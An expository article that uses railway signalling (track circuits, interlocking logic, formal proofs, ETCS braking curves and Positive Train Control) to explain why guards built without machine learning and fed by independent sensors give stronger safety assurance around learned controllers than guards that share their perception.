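# Independent, Non-Learned Safeguards Around Learned AI Controllers: What Railway Signalling Shows

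## Why put a limit outside the learned system

A learned policy is a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network what it will do in every situation, so safety engineers often add a guard, a separate component that checks the policy's actions and overrides any that would break a stated safety property. To do this, the guard needs information about the world. It can get this from the same trained software that the policy uses or from a non-learned channel, which is any source with no trained model in it, such as a track sensor, a signalling message or a terrain database. How much protection the guard gives depends heavily on which source it uses.

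Suppose a learned policy drives a train. Perception software interprets images from a forward-facing camera and reports the colour of each signal. At one red signal, low sun falls on the lens and the software reports green. The policy keeps the train at speed, which is the correct response to a green signal.

Suppose first that the guard gets the signal's colour from the same camera software, which has misread red as green. The guard compares "keep speed" with "signal green", finds no conflict and allows the action. The train then passes the red signal even if the guard's code has no errors.

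Now suppose that trackside equipment sets the limit. It sends the train a movement authority, which is permission to run to a stated point and no further, and that point lies short of the red signal. Train protection, the system that brakes a train about to exceed its speed limit or movement authority, uses that message and the train's measured speed and position, so it applies the brakes whatever the camera software reports. Fowler and Graebner (2023), in *An IEC 61508 Viewpoint on the Safety Assessment of Railway Control Systems*, describe a metro in which automatic train operation does the driving, while protection continuously compares the actual speed with the safe speed for that stretch of line and triggers the emergency brake if the train exceeds it. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes automatic operation as driving inside an envelope that protection enforces. A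 person, a conventional program or a learned policy could drive inside the same envelope. However, the envelope covers only what the signalling reports, so it would not stop the train for a tree across the rails.

### Local model, domain model and two kinds of guard

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes two models on which a guard depends. The local model describes the immediate surroundings, which for a train includes its position, its speed and what the next signal shows. The domain model describes how the things in the local model behave, such as how quickly a train of a given weight slows down and what a red signal forbids. To test a proposed action, the guard starts from the local model, uses the domain model to calculate what would follow, and rejects the action if the result breaks the safety property.

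When the signal was misread, the domain model was sound but the local model was false. Engineers can write a domain model from physics and the rule book and check it without time pressure, but the local model changes from second to second. A conventional controller fills in the local model from direct sensor readings, such as speed, while a self-driving car has to use machine learning to construct it from camera and laser images. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that the guard checks each proposed action against the car's own model of the road. It will therefore approve a dangerous action whenever that model is wrong about something relevant to that action, even if traditional methods have brought the guard's checking logic to a very high standard.

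Their longer report therefore classifies guarded systems by whether the guard itself uses machine learning. A system is assuredly guarded if its guard uses no machine learning, either to perceive the surroundings or to choose its own action, and unassuredly guarded otherwise. "Assured" here means that confidence in the safety claim is justified by evidence and argument of the kind a certifying authority would accept.

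Bloomfield and Rushby's example of an assuredly guarded system is an aircraft inside a geofence, a boundary that engineers store as coordinates. The aircraft may use any amount of learned software to decide where to fly. To keep it inside the fence, the guard needs only the aircraft's position and velocity from satellite navigation and ordinary instruments, the boundary from a database, and a domain model, based on flight mechanics, of how much room the aircraft needs to turn. The guard takes over when any further delay would carry the aircraft across the boundary, and it can calculate this without recognising any objects.

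Their self-driving car is different because a guard to prevent collisions in traffic needs the positions of other cars, cyclists, pedestrians and lane edges, and no outside channel reports all of these. The guard has to perceive them itself, which requires machine learning with present methods. Such a guard can still be worth having. It catches bad decisions the policy makes when its perception is correct, and it may also catch some of the policy's perception errors if the two systems perceive differently enough. Engineers have no way to show how many of those perception errors it would catch.

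The same car can also carry a narrower guard that does qualify. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple radar and control laws that engineers derive from vehicle dynamics. Engineers can strongly assure this system for a task as limited as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. However, it may brake for a harmless object, or when the main system was already planning to steer around the obstacle. It also brakes harshly where earlier, gentler slowing would have been enough, may cause a collision from behind, and does not protect against dangers outside its limited task. The label therefore applies to a guard and a particular hazard, not to a whole vehicle. For example, a train under signalling protection is assuredly guarded against passing the end of its movement authority, but it is unassuredly guarded against hitting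 people on the track if it has only a camera to detect them.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

One requirement railway engineers place on a safety function is a limit on its dangerous failures per hour. They group these limits into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the hourly ranges from EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling equipment, in the edition of the Dutch standards body NEN (2018). It also gives the average time between dangerous failures that each range implies for one function running continuously.

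| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

These times are so long because a national network has thousands of machines, and each failure can kill many people. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the Copenhagen Metro, speed-profile control and interlocking are at SIL 4 and door management is at SIL 3. Interlocking is the trackside function that lets a train proceed only when its route is set, locked and clear. A trade-press guide, Railway-News' *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, puts automatic train operation, which does the driving, typically at SIL 2 and mainline signalling at SIL 4.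 Railways therefore already accept a driving system perhaps a hundred times less dependable than the system that limits it.

Learned components fall far short of all these levels. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, most of whom work for the train manufacturer Alstom, write that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy and that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Accuracy is measured per image and the SIL limits are set per hour, but a rough conversion shows the size of the gap. If a camera system reads 99 signals in 100 correctly and the train passes twenty signals an hour, the system misreads one about every five hours. Even if only one misreading in a thousand were dangerous, the dangerous failure rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, twenty times the loosest limit of SIL 1. Better models would narrow the gap, but their developers would still have to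 prove the improvement to a safety authority, and *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) reports that the European railway standards offer no concrete pathway for machine learning in train control.

Even a low measured rate would not be enough to reach the level. The standard also sets conditions on quality management, safety management and technical design, and all of them must be met along with the rate. This is because the rate covers random failures, such as a component wearing out. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, and NEN's text calls them not feasible to quantify. A trained network does not wear out, and its misreadings are almost all systematic failures.

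### What testing can show

Running a system without failure cannot, in practice, show that it meets the highest safety level, because the run would have to be too long. If dangerous failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, an engineer needs a failure-free record so long that a system failing at rate λ would have had only a 5 per cent chance of producing it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the strict end of SIL 4, the record would have to cover three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

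*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates the results of the same rule for each level. Demonstrating the least strict SIL 4 target, one failure in 100 million hours, takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. For 99 per cent confidence, the factor of 3 becomes 4.6. Other well-known figures rest on slightly different assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby's 115,000 years is based on even odds instead of 95 per cent confidence. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated 1.14 million years in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) because they used a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour flight, or one in ten billion per hour.

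Ten thousand trains running day and night would together collect three billion hours in about 34 years, provided that none of them failed and nobody changed the software in the meantime. The second condition is hard for a learned policy to meet, because its developers will want to retrain it. Statisticians have looked for ways to count an old version's record towards a new one, but these methods assume that the change was an improvement. For software of any kind, Ladkin adds that somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure, and that the inputs during the trial must have the same distribution as those in later use. A difference between the two can easily go unnoticed. In one case Ladkin describes, developers were certain that their software did not depend on satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a jammer.

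Developers also cannot rely on finding faults, repairing them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on experimental data from six programs. Even if reliability kept improving at the observed rate, finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They also found that systems handling fewer inputs need less testing time. A program that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years, at a tenth of a second per test. That helps with some protection functions that act rarely, but not with a controller that reads a camera many times a second.

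Developers of self-driving cars met the same obstacle and turned to other methods, which *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) summarises. They test chosen scenarios instead of accumulating distance, or they deliberately oversample dangerous events and correct the estimate afterwards. Both methods find faults and save a great deal of time, but they are weaker as proof of a very low failure rate. Neither accounts for a scenario that nobody thought of, and Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that both typically need a validated simulation, detailed data or firm prior assumptions. They also show that an assessor who tries to use logs from real driving cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if the logs record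 that a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to guards, which complicates the case for outside limits. No railway interlocking went through the 34,000 years of testing this would require before it entered service. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (2019), Roger Short, a retired signalling engineer, examined whether SIL 4 equipment achieves its rate in practice. He counted about 710 million equipment hours with no known accident from an unsafe failure. By the rule of three, that supports an accident rate below about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But most unsafe failures cause no accident. British trains passed signals at danger, in ways that could have led to an accident, about 500 times for each accident that resulted. Short applied a ratio of that order to equipment failures and got an unsafe failure rate between 10⁻⁷ and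 10⁻⁶ per hour, the range of SIL 2. When he included guesses for the equipment missing from his count, the estimate fell to 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4. Three decades of service are therefore consistent with the claimed rate but do not establish it.

People understand how conventional guards work, and this understanding makes up for the lack of a long enough record. The developers of an interlocking can state its hazards, explain why each part of the design prevents them, and show that the program does what the design requires. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, cite aviation as evidence that this is enough to build a system correctly, because no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The accidents involving software came from wrong requirements, such as those for the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not deal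 with the failure of a single sensor. Engineers lack this detailed understanding of learned components, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that where engineers can give only weak assurance for one part, the architecture must include another part that compensates. Their 2025 paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, goes further and advises engineers to treat every learned part as an untrusted black box. Researchers who hope to make the AI component itself trustworthy dispute this position. The aircraft record is also a warning to anyone who builds a guard, because even a guard that works perfectly enforces only the property its engineers wrote down.

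Railways are the case to study because trains often cannot stop within the distance the driver can see, so drivers have long depended on information from outside the cab to know whether the line ahead is free. *RailVQA* (2026) lists long braking distances among the physical constraints on safe train operation.

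## How interlocking decides whether a train may proceed

A train often cannot stop within the distance its driver can see, so railways divide the line into sections and admit only one train to a section at a time, a practice called block working. The driver waits for a signal before entering a section, and the signaller who operates it must first make sure that the section is empty. Vanit-Anunchai (2014), in *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables*, explains that a section between two stations involves two signallers, and that because a human error could cause a collision, equipment called block instruments restricts what they can do.

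Signallers once relied on what they saw and what their colleagues reported to judge whether a section of track was empty. Electrical detection replaced that judgement with a measurement.

### Detecting a train

A track circuit uses the rails as wires. Insulated joints separate the rails of one section from those of the next. A power supply at one end of the section applies a low voltage across the two rails, and the coil of a relay, an electrically operated switch, connects them at the other end. While the section is empty, current runs along one rail, through the coil and back along the other, and the coil holds the relay's contacts up to show that the section is clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles join the two rails and give the current an easier path. Too little current then reaches the coil, so the contacts drop and the section reads as occupied. Déharbe, Molinero Perez and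 Sabatier (2017), in *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System*, put the delay on the Paris metro at about 200 milliseconds.

A broken wire or a failed power supply also cuts off current to the relay's coil, so the contacts drop just as they do for a train. A broken rail usually has the same effect, because the supply and the relay are at opposite ends of the section and the current has to travel its whole length. These faults therefore make the section appear occupied, and the signal stays red.

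The American engineer William Robinson first tried the opposite arrangement. In the system he first demonstrated in 1870, the signal showed a clear line when no current reached it, so a broken wire gave the same indication as an empty section. In 1872 he replaced it with the circuit described above, and American law now requires that design. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Principle, closed circuit*, defines it as a normally energised circuit whose interruption puts the equipment it controls into "its most restrictive condition", and applies the principle to every control circuit that affects the safety of train operation. Engineers call such equipment fail-safe, meaning that foreseeable faults lead to the safe state, which for a train is usually a stop. In a track circuit, the loss of current itself produces that state, so no software has to diagnose the fault first.

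The physics of a track circuit does not make every fault safe. Rust, sand or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, so that current still reaches the coil and an occupied section reads as clear. Wrong-side failures like this, in which a signalling system permits what it should forbid, have caused collisions. The American rule on *Track circuit requirements* makes allowance for contamination that prevents detection, but it requires a railway that knows of such conditions to take other measures to protect trains.

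The Australian rail safety regulator ONRSR (2025) lists axle counters as a replacement for track circuits where contamination or poor wheel contact is a problem. Sensors at each end of a section count the axles entering and leaving, and the system treats the section as clear when the two counts match. Rust does not affect the count, but the counter passes no current through the rails, so it cannot detect a broken rail.

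An axle counter relies on a stored count, whereas a track circuit measures the present state of the section and automatically shows it as clear once the train or fault has gone. After a miscount or a power cut, an axle counter shows the section as occupied, even if it is empty, until somebody resets the count to zero. If a train or a single wagon is still inside, the reset makes the occupied section show as clear.

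Railways control this risk with procedures. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Resetting of Frauscher Axle Counter Systems* (2023) includes a reset with a "sweep train", which passes through the section to prove it empty before normal running resumes. For resets during engineering work, Sydney Trains has a form, *Axle Counter Track Section Unconditional Reset Assurance*, that names the signaller, a protection officer and two licensed signalling staff and records the assurances given. During an unconditional reset, safety depends on what these people report instead of on a measurement.

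### What has to be true before the signal clears

At a junction, a train may proceed only if the section ahead is empty and the points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another, lie the right way and will stay there. Engineers call the two positions of a set of points normal and reverse, and the path from one signal to the next a route. The interlocking's control table lists, for every route, the conditions that must be met before the route's signal may show "proceed".

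After commanding points to move, the interlocking checks that they have moved. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes how Belgian interlockings send the command and then compare it with the position that the equipment reports. In the British system examined in Morley's *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (1996), electrical contacts at the points close when the rails reach one position or the other. If neither contact closes, the interlocking cannot confirm the points' position and does not clear the signal.

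The control table also excludes conflicting routes. For one route at Panthong, the Thai station that Vanit-Anunchai modelled, the table lists six conflicting routes, and the interlocking will not set the route while any of the six is in force. The table also covers trains that fail to stop. An arriving train at Panthong that ran past its red signal could hit another train departing over the points beyond. The arriving train's route therefore locks those points in the position that rules out the departure, a measure engineers call flank protection, although the route ends before it reaches them.

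If a signaller cancelled a route just as a train came up to its green signal, the driver might be unable to stop before the points moved. Approach locking prevents this. Once a train occupies the section leading up to a cleared signal, the signaller can no longer cancel the route in the ordinary way. An emergency cancellation is still possible, but at Panthong the interlocking then holds the route for another four minutes. After a train has passed, the interlocking releases the route, often piece by piece behind the train, so that other trains can use the track.

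### A junction with two conflicting routes

James, Moller and colleagues (2014), in *On modelling and verifying railway interlockings*, use a small station that their partner in the signalling industry proposed. A main track and a side track join there at a set of points called P102. Route R12 leads out from the main track through sections AD, AE and AF. Route R112 leads out from the side track through BD, AE and AF. These are their entries in the station's tables:

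| Route | Required position of P102 | Sections that must be clear | P102 released when the train occupies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R12, from the main track | Normal | AD, AE, AF | AF |
| R112, from the side track | Reverse | BD, AE, AF | AF |

The two routes conflict because they need P102 in opposite positions and share two sections. Suppose a train is waiting on the main track and the signaller requests R12. The interlocking then takes the following steps, in the order Morley gives for British practice.

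1. It checks that R112 is not holding P102, and that the points are either already normal or free to move. If this check fails, it discards the request.
2. It locks P102 for R12. From now on it will refuse any request for R112.
3. It commands the points to normal.
4. It checks that the contacts at P102 report normal, that the side track's signal is red and that the signal lamps are drawing current.
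5. It checks that AD, AE and AF are clear, and changes the main track's signal to "proceed".
6. Once the train has passed, it returns the signal to red. It releases P102 when the train reaches AF. The rear of a long train may still be on AE, the section that contains the points. However, an interlocking keeps points locked while their section is occupied, as Déharbe and colleagues note. P102 is therefore not yet free to move, and a new request for R112 would fail at the first step, before any command reached the points.

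Suppose that P102 moves correctly to normal but the wire from its detector has broken. At the fourth step, the interlocking receives no report of "normal". Its input would be the same if a stone had jammed the points halfway, so it must respond the same way and keep the signal red. The side track's train cannot leave either, because P102 is still locked for R12. A harmless fault has stopped both trains until staff deal with it. A contact stuck closed would be dangerous, because it could report "normal" with the points in some other position.

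In the last case the detector works, but a wagon has rolled onto AE. The points lock and the detector shows "normal", but the interlocking stops at the fifth step because the relay for AE is down. A power cut to that track circuit would have the same result. The main track's signal clears only when AE is detected as unoccupied again.

For a learned policy, the important feature of these three cases is the source of the interlocking's information: relay positions, point contacts and lamp currents, all measured on the track, and nothing that the driver saw. Morley explains that drivers can know little about the network's layout or where other trains are, so railways make the interlocking responsible for safety and require drivers only to obey signals and speed limits. If camera software on the waiting train reported an empty line ahead, the wagon on AE would still keep the signal red. A red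 signal cannot stop a train by itself, however, so train protection enforces it.

### From notched bars to voting computers

Engineers first built this logic mechanically. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest mechanical interlocking to 1843. The engineer Olwen Morgan describes the London Underground's machines in a mailing-list exchange preserved by Bennett (2019) in *Interesting new publication about safety for autonomous vehicles*. They contain notched vertical and horizontal metal bars that fit together only in arrangements corresponding to safe settings of points and signals, so the bars physically prevent a signaller from setting conflicting routes.

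Relays took over the logic from 1929. In a relay interlocking, the current that clears a signal has to pass through a contact for each required condition, so one open contact keeps the signal red. Computer interlockings followed from 1978. They are cheaper and easier to alter, but they don't naturally fail safely. A relay that loses power drops and breaks the circuit, whereas a faulty processor may produce any output, including "proceed". Bennett, who designed control software for a robot that handled nuclear fuel, thought that making software locking as robust as mechanical locking would be "a tall ask".

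In British Rail's Solid State Interlocking, which Morley describes, three identical processors carry out every safety calculation and compare their outputs. If one disagrees with the other two, the system disconnects it and keeps running as long as the remaining pair agree. Smaller modules beside the track switch the signals and points. Each module has duplicated circuits and turns its signals red if the circuits disagree or if it detects a fault. The processors exchange messages with every module about once a second or faster, and a module also goes to its safe state if the messages stop arriving on time. After a complete loss of power, the processors first command everything to the safe state and ignore route requests until they receive fresh reports from the track.

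This arrangement protects against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the program, because all three processors run the same program. They would all produce the same wrong output, and the vote would let it through. The program is small, about 20 kilobytes, and engineers analysed it module by module before testing it. Some railways now go further and prove their software correct.

### What a proof covers

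In the B method, engineers first state in set theory and logic what a program must do, then turn that statement into code in small steps. Each step generates proof obligations, which are mathematical claims that the more detailed version still satisfies the original statement. Software proves most of them, and engineers prove the rest. For the protection software of the driverless Line 14 in Paris, ter Beek and colleagues report 27,800 proof obligations, of which about 8 per cent needed manual work. The developers relied on the proofs instead of unit testing the safety-critical components, but they still tested the integrated system. Interlockings suit the method well because they mostly evaluate true-or-false conditions on the state of the track, according to *Formal methods for Railways* (2020) by CLEARSY, the French company that maintains the main B tool.

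Such a proof establishes that the code meets its specification. Whether that keeps trains apart depends on how trains, track and staff behave. Engineers can also prove that trains stay apart, using an extension called Event-B, but only from stated assumptions. Busard and colleagues assume that trains obey signals, and James and colleagues assume that track equipment reacts at once and has no defects. According to CLEARSY's *System Level Formal Verification*, the proof team for New York's Flushing line delivered the proof with a "book of assumptions" that the railway must validate and recheck whenever the system changes.

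Writing down the assumptions can reveal conditions that the designers never recorded. Déharbe and colleagues found one in Octys, a system that controls Paris metro trains by radio on lines that keep their older interlockings. A failed track circuit reports its section as occupied, which holds up traffic. To avoid this, Octys can also calculate where trains are, and the interlocking then treats a section as free if either the track circuit or the calculation reports it free. This improves the service, but it makes detection less simple than with a track circuit alone, and the calculation is slower than a relay.

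The danger comes as a train moves from one section into the next. If the interlocking registers the old section as free before it registers the new one as occupied, the train briefly disappears, and points ahead of it could unlock. Let T_max be the longest delay before the interlocking registers an occupied section, and T_min the shortest delay before it registers a vacated one. A train of length L at speed v needs a time of L/v between its front entering the new section and its rear leaving the old one. The train therefore stays visible if

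T_max − T_min ≤ L/v

for the shortest train at the highest permitted speed. For a 75-metre train at 20 metres per second, to take round figures, the two delays could differ by at most 3.75 seconds. The real settings of Octys satisfied the condition, but the design documents contained neither the condition nor the argument for it. An engineer who later shortened the trains or slowed the calculation would have had no warning. The whole analysis also takes the safety of the older interlocking as given, because the team had no detailed knowledge of its design.

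### Whether the data match the track

Most computer interlockings run the same general program at every station and load it with data describing the local routes, points and sections. A correct program with wrong data is dangerous, and proving the program correct does not reveal errors in the data. The safety condition is also general. A worked example in *Why does it fail?* (2026) illustrates that it applies to a particular station only after somebody supplies a description of the layout.

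James and colleagues show how a plausible-looking control table can cause a collision. At the entrance to their station, another set of points sends trains to the main track when in its normal position and to the side track when in reverse. They swapped the two positions in the table. The altered table still passed every internal consistency check, including checks that each route specified a position for its points and required its own sections to be clear. But a train with permission for the main track would now run onto the side track and could stop there. The main track's sections would still read as clear, so the interlocking could grant the same route again and send a second train into the first.

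To catch such errors, the checker needs a description of the track that does not come from the interlocking's own data. Busard and colleagues wrote a separate description for Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes, and then used model checking, in which a program examines every state the system can reach. The program tested 132 conditions in under fifteen minutes. It also found the errors they planted in the interlocking data, including one that let points move under a train and one that led to a collision. For the larger station of Braine l'Alleud, *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) also takes the layout from a separate file. Neither method can detect a mistake that appears in both descriptions, or a layout plan that differs from the rails on the ground, so somebody has to compare the plan with the track.

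Checking this much data by hand is slow and unreliable. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) reports that people usually needed more than six months to check 100,000 items against 200 rules. Engineers now write the rules in the mathematical language of B and use a program to look for violations. Ter Beek and colleagues recount that when Siemens first tried this on data containing three deliberate errors, the program found all three and a real defect that reviewers had missed. After a French high-speed train ran at 165 km/h in 2019 through points limited to 100 km/h, investigators recommended formal proof tools for assessing how railways validate such data.

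Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, catalogued 147 rules from the European train control specifications and found that their tool could check only 43 of them from the track data it reads. Checking the others requires simulating the on-board equipment, fully decoding the messages or knowing operating practice. Their project also uses a language model to draft the rules, but a conventional solver and human reviewers decide which drafts to keep.

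### When the train reports its own position

In the station example, all the information came from equipment on the track, but newer systems get some of it from the train. Under moving block, the system spaces trains by their calculated positions rather than by fixed sections, which lets them run closer together. Octys also uses reported positions, along with track circuits. Onboard equipment estimates the train's position using a stored map, beacons between the rails and sensors that measure distance travelled. It sends the estimate to a trackside computer that issues movement authorities.

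Déharbe and colleagues describe a signal that turns red just as a train reaches it. The train may have passed the signal, which turns it red automatically, or a signaller may have cancelled the route in an emergency. The trackside computer often cannot tell which happened, because the last reported position is always a few seconds old and only approximate. Braking every time would stop trains that were running normally, but never braking could let a train reach points that were about to move. Octys therefore waits before it commands the brakes, but only until the latest moment, supplied by the proof, at which the train can still stop before the interlocking releases the cancelled route.

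The beacons and distance sensors in Octys contain no trained model, so its movement authorities still don't depend on a learned driver's perception. That would change if an operator replaced the beacons and sensors with software that located the train from camera images. An error in that software could give the trackside computer the wrong position for the train, and the computer would use that position to set movement authorities for both this train and the one behind it.

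## How train protection overrules whoever is driving

Early metros enforced red signals with train stops, metal arms beside the rail that rise when the signal is red. If a train runs past the signal, the arm strikes a lever under the train. The lever opens a valve in the air-brake pipe, and the escaping air applies the emergency brake whatever the driver does.

A train stop acts only once the train has reached the red signal, so the track beyond the signal has to be clear for a full braking distance. A metro train that passes the signal at 60 km/h and slows at 1 m/s² takes about 140 metres to stop. A main-line train at 160 km/h can take more than 1,400 metres. *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), published by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), compares train protection to a parachute and describes a system that reacts only when the train passes a red signal as, at best,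 a parachute that "opens up too close from the ground".

The European Train Control System (ETCS), the European Union's standard train protection system, brakes the train before it reaches its limit. To do this, the system needs the location of the limit, the train's speed and the train's braking ability.

### How the limit reaches the train

Once the interlocking has set and locked a route, trackside equipment turns it into a movement authority, which gives the distance the train may run. Speed limits and gradients are sent with it. At ETCS Level 1, the train picks up this information from balises, electronic beacons fixed between the rails. At Level 2, a trackside computer called a radio block centre sends it by radio, so a new authority can reach the train anywhere on the line, and the balises mainly mark positions.

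Equipment on the train measures its speed and the distance it has run since the last balise, and stores the train's length and braking performance. The on-board computer uses this data to predict the train's braking curve, which is how its speed would fall with distance under emergency braking. Several times a second, it calculates the last point at which the emergency brake could still stop the train in time. If the train reaches that point, ETCS orders the emergency brake whatever the driver is doing. In a sudden danger, UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), a specification from the consortium of European signalling suppliers, requires ETCS to order braking within one second of the train receiving an emergency message that calls for it.

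A human driver gets a chance to brake before the system intervenes. In ERA's examples for passenger trains, an instruction to start braking appears on the cab display nine seconds before the train would exceed the permitted speed. If the driver does nothing, the emergency brake comes on four seconds after that speed would be exceeded, with an audible warning in between. On some trains, ETCS first applies the ordinary service brake, early enough to make the emergency brake unnecessary, because frequent emergency braking can damage trains and track.

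### Stopping from 160 km/h

Suppose a train is travelling at 160 km/h, or 44.44 m/s, and its operator can guarantee a deceleration of 0.7 m/s². If v is the speed, a the deceleration, t the delay before the brakes take full effect and e the possible error in the measured position, the train must start to brake at a distance of

D = v²/2a + vt + e

from the end of its authority. The first term is 44.44²/(2 × 0.7), or about 1,411 metres. A delay of five seconds adds 222 metres, if the train keeps its full speed until the brakes take hold.

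UNISIG permits a position error of 5 metres plus 5 per cent of the distance run since the last balise. A thousand metres after the last balise, the train could be 55 metres further on than its equipment has measured. The permitted speed error is 2 km/h at low speeds and rises to 12 km/h at 500 km/h. At 160 km/h it is about 4.8 km/h, or 3 per cent. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a train going 3 per cent faster than measured needs about 6 per cent more distance to stop. Finally, a downhill slope of 10 metres per kilometre reduces its deceleration by about 0.1 m/s².

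| Allowance | Added distance | Braking must start at |
|---|---|---|
| None: level track, immediate braking, exact measurements | – | 1,411 m |
| Five-second delay | 222 m | 1,633 m |
| Position error, 1,000 m after the last balise | 55 m | 1,688 m |
| Speed reading 4.8 km/h too low | 92 m | 1,780 m |
| Downhill slope of 10 m per km | 249 m | 2,029 m |

Each allowance moves the braking point earlier, and together they move it 618 metres. The measurements could be wrong in either direction, but the computer allows only for the dangerous one, in which the train is faster and further ahead than measured. If the measurements were exact, the train would stop short of its limit. Engineers can recover some of this distance by improving the measurements. If the last balise were 300 metres behind instead of 1,000, for example, the position allowance would fall from 55 metres to 20.

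The figure of 0.7 m/s² already includes a margin. ERA defines safe deceleration as what the train "is assumed to achieve with a certain confidence level". For trains of fixed make-up, engineers multiply the emergency brake's nominal deceleration by two factors, one for variation between brake components and component failures, and one for wet rails. For example, a nominal 1.2 m/s² multiplied by 0.72 and 0.82 gives 0.71 m/s². All three values are within the ranges in ERA's example of a three-coach train. The railway that owns the track chooses the confidence level. In ERA's example it is 99.999999 per cent, so on dry rails one emergency stop in 100 million would fall short of the assumed deceleration.

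ERA's three-coach train, running at 160 km/h down a slope of 10 metres per kilometre, needs 2,107 metres to stop after the first instruction to brake. It covers 578 of those metres during the driver's thirteen seconds. On level track, with its nominal deceleration and no delay, the same train could stop in about 800 metres.

Such caution reduces the number of trains a line can carry, and it can make the protection system intervene when nothing is wrong. *ETCS Braking curves*, by engineers at the Czech signalling supplier AŽD, considers a train that is already braking gently and would stop 30 metres before its limit. It reports that ETCS could still intervene, and attributes this to two assumptions that make the curves stricter than necessary.

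### When the limit is another train

On a line with fixed sections, a train's authority has to end before the first occupied section, even if the train ahead has nearly left it. Under moving block, the authority extends to just behind the train ahead.

Suppose a 200-metre train reports that its front is at the 5,000-metre mark and that it passed its last balise 600 metres ago. The permitted position error is 35 metres, so its rear could be as far back as 4,765 metres. If the section it occupies begins at 4,000 metres, fixed sections would stop the following train there, but moving block would let it run up to 765 metres further. The position report is a few seconds old by the time the trackside computer uses it, which is safe as long as the train ahead has not rolled backwards, because its rear is then no closer than calculated.

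The calculation also assumes that the train is intact. If the last wagon has broken away, a track circuit would detect it, but the train's position report would not reveal it. The trackside computer therefore needs separate confirmation that the train is complete. The European Commission's current rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), make the on-board function for this optional unless the trackside system requires it. They also treat the former ETCS Level 3, which was intended for this kind of operation, as part of Level 2.

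Metros commonly use moving block as part of communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains and trackside computers are in continuous radio contact. Metro trains usually keep the same carriages together, so part of a train is much less likely to be left behind than on a freight line. Some CBTC systems still use fixed detection, such as Octys in Paris, which combines calculated positions with track circuits.

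### Four accidents named in American law

In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Its driver had been sending text messages. Within weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required Positive Train Control on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials. The law defines the system by the accidents it must be designed to prevent:

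- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering a work zone without permission
- trains running through a switch (the American term for points) left in the wrong position.

To prevent collisions, the on-board computer needs to know how far the train is authorized to travel, and to prevent derailments it needs the speed limit for each stretch of track. For work zones, it needs the zone's boundaries and permission from the person in charge. For switches, it needs a report of their position from the track. On most American freight railways, the computer finds its own position by satellite navigation and compares it with a stored track database. As in ETCS, it calculates a braking curve and stops the train if the driver does not respond.

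The law does not specify a technology, so railways could add the system to the signalling they already had. The list also limits what the law requires. It excludes, for example, a collision with a car on a level crossing, because the system could not detect the car from train movements and track data.

### Automatic driving under ETCS

Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at stations in place of the driver. *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), written by EUG, the association of railways that use the European system, allows ATO to drive only where ETCS is guaranteeing the train's safe movement. ETCS can operate without ATO.

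ETCS receives the movement authority, speed limits and gradients described above. ATO receives a timetable and its own description of the track from a separate trackside system. ETCS also sends ATO its current limits and the parameters of the braking calculation. ATO uses all this to find a speed that keeps to the timetable, saves energy and stays within the ETCS limits.

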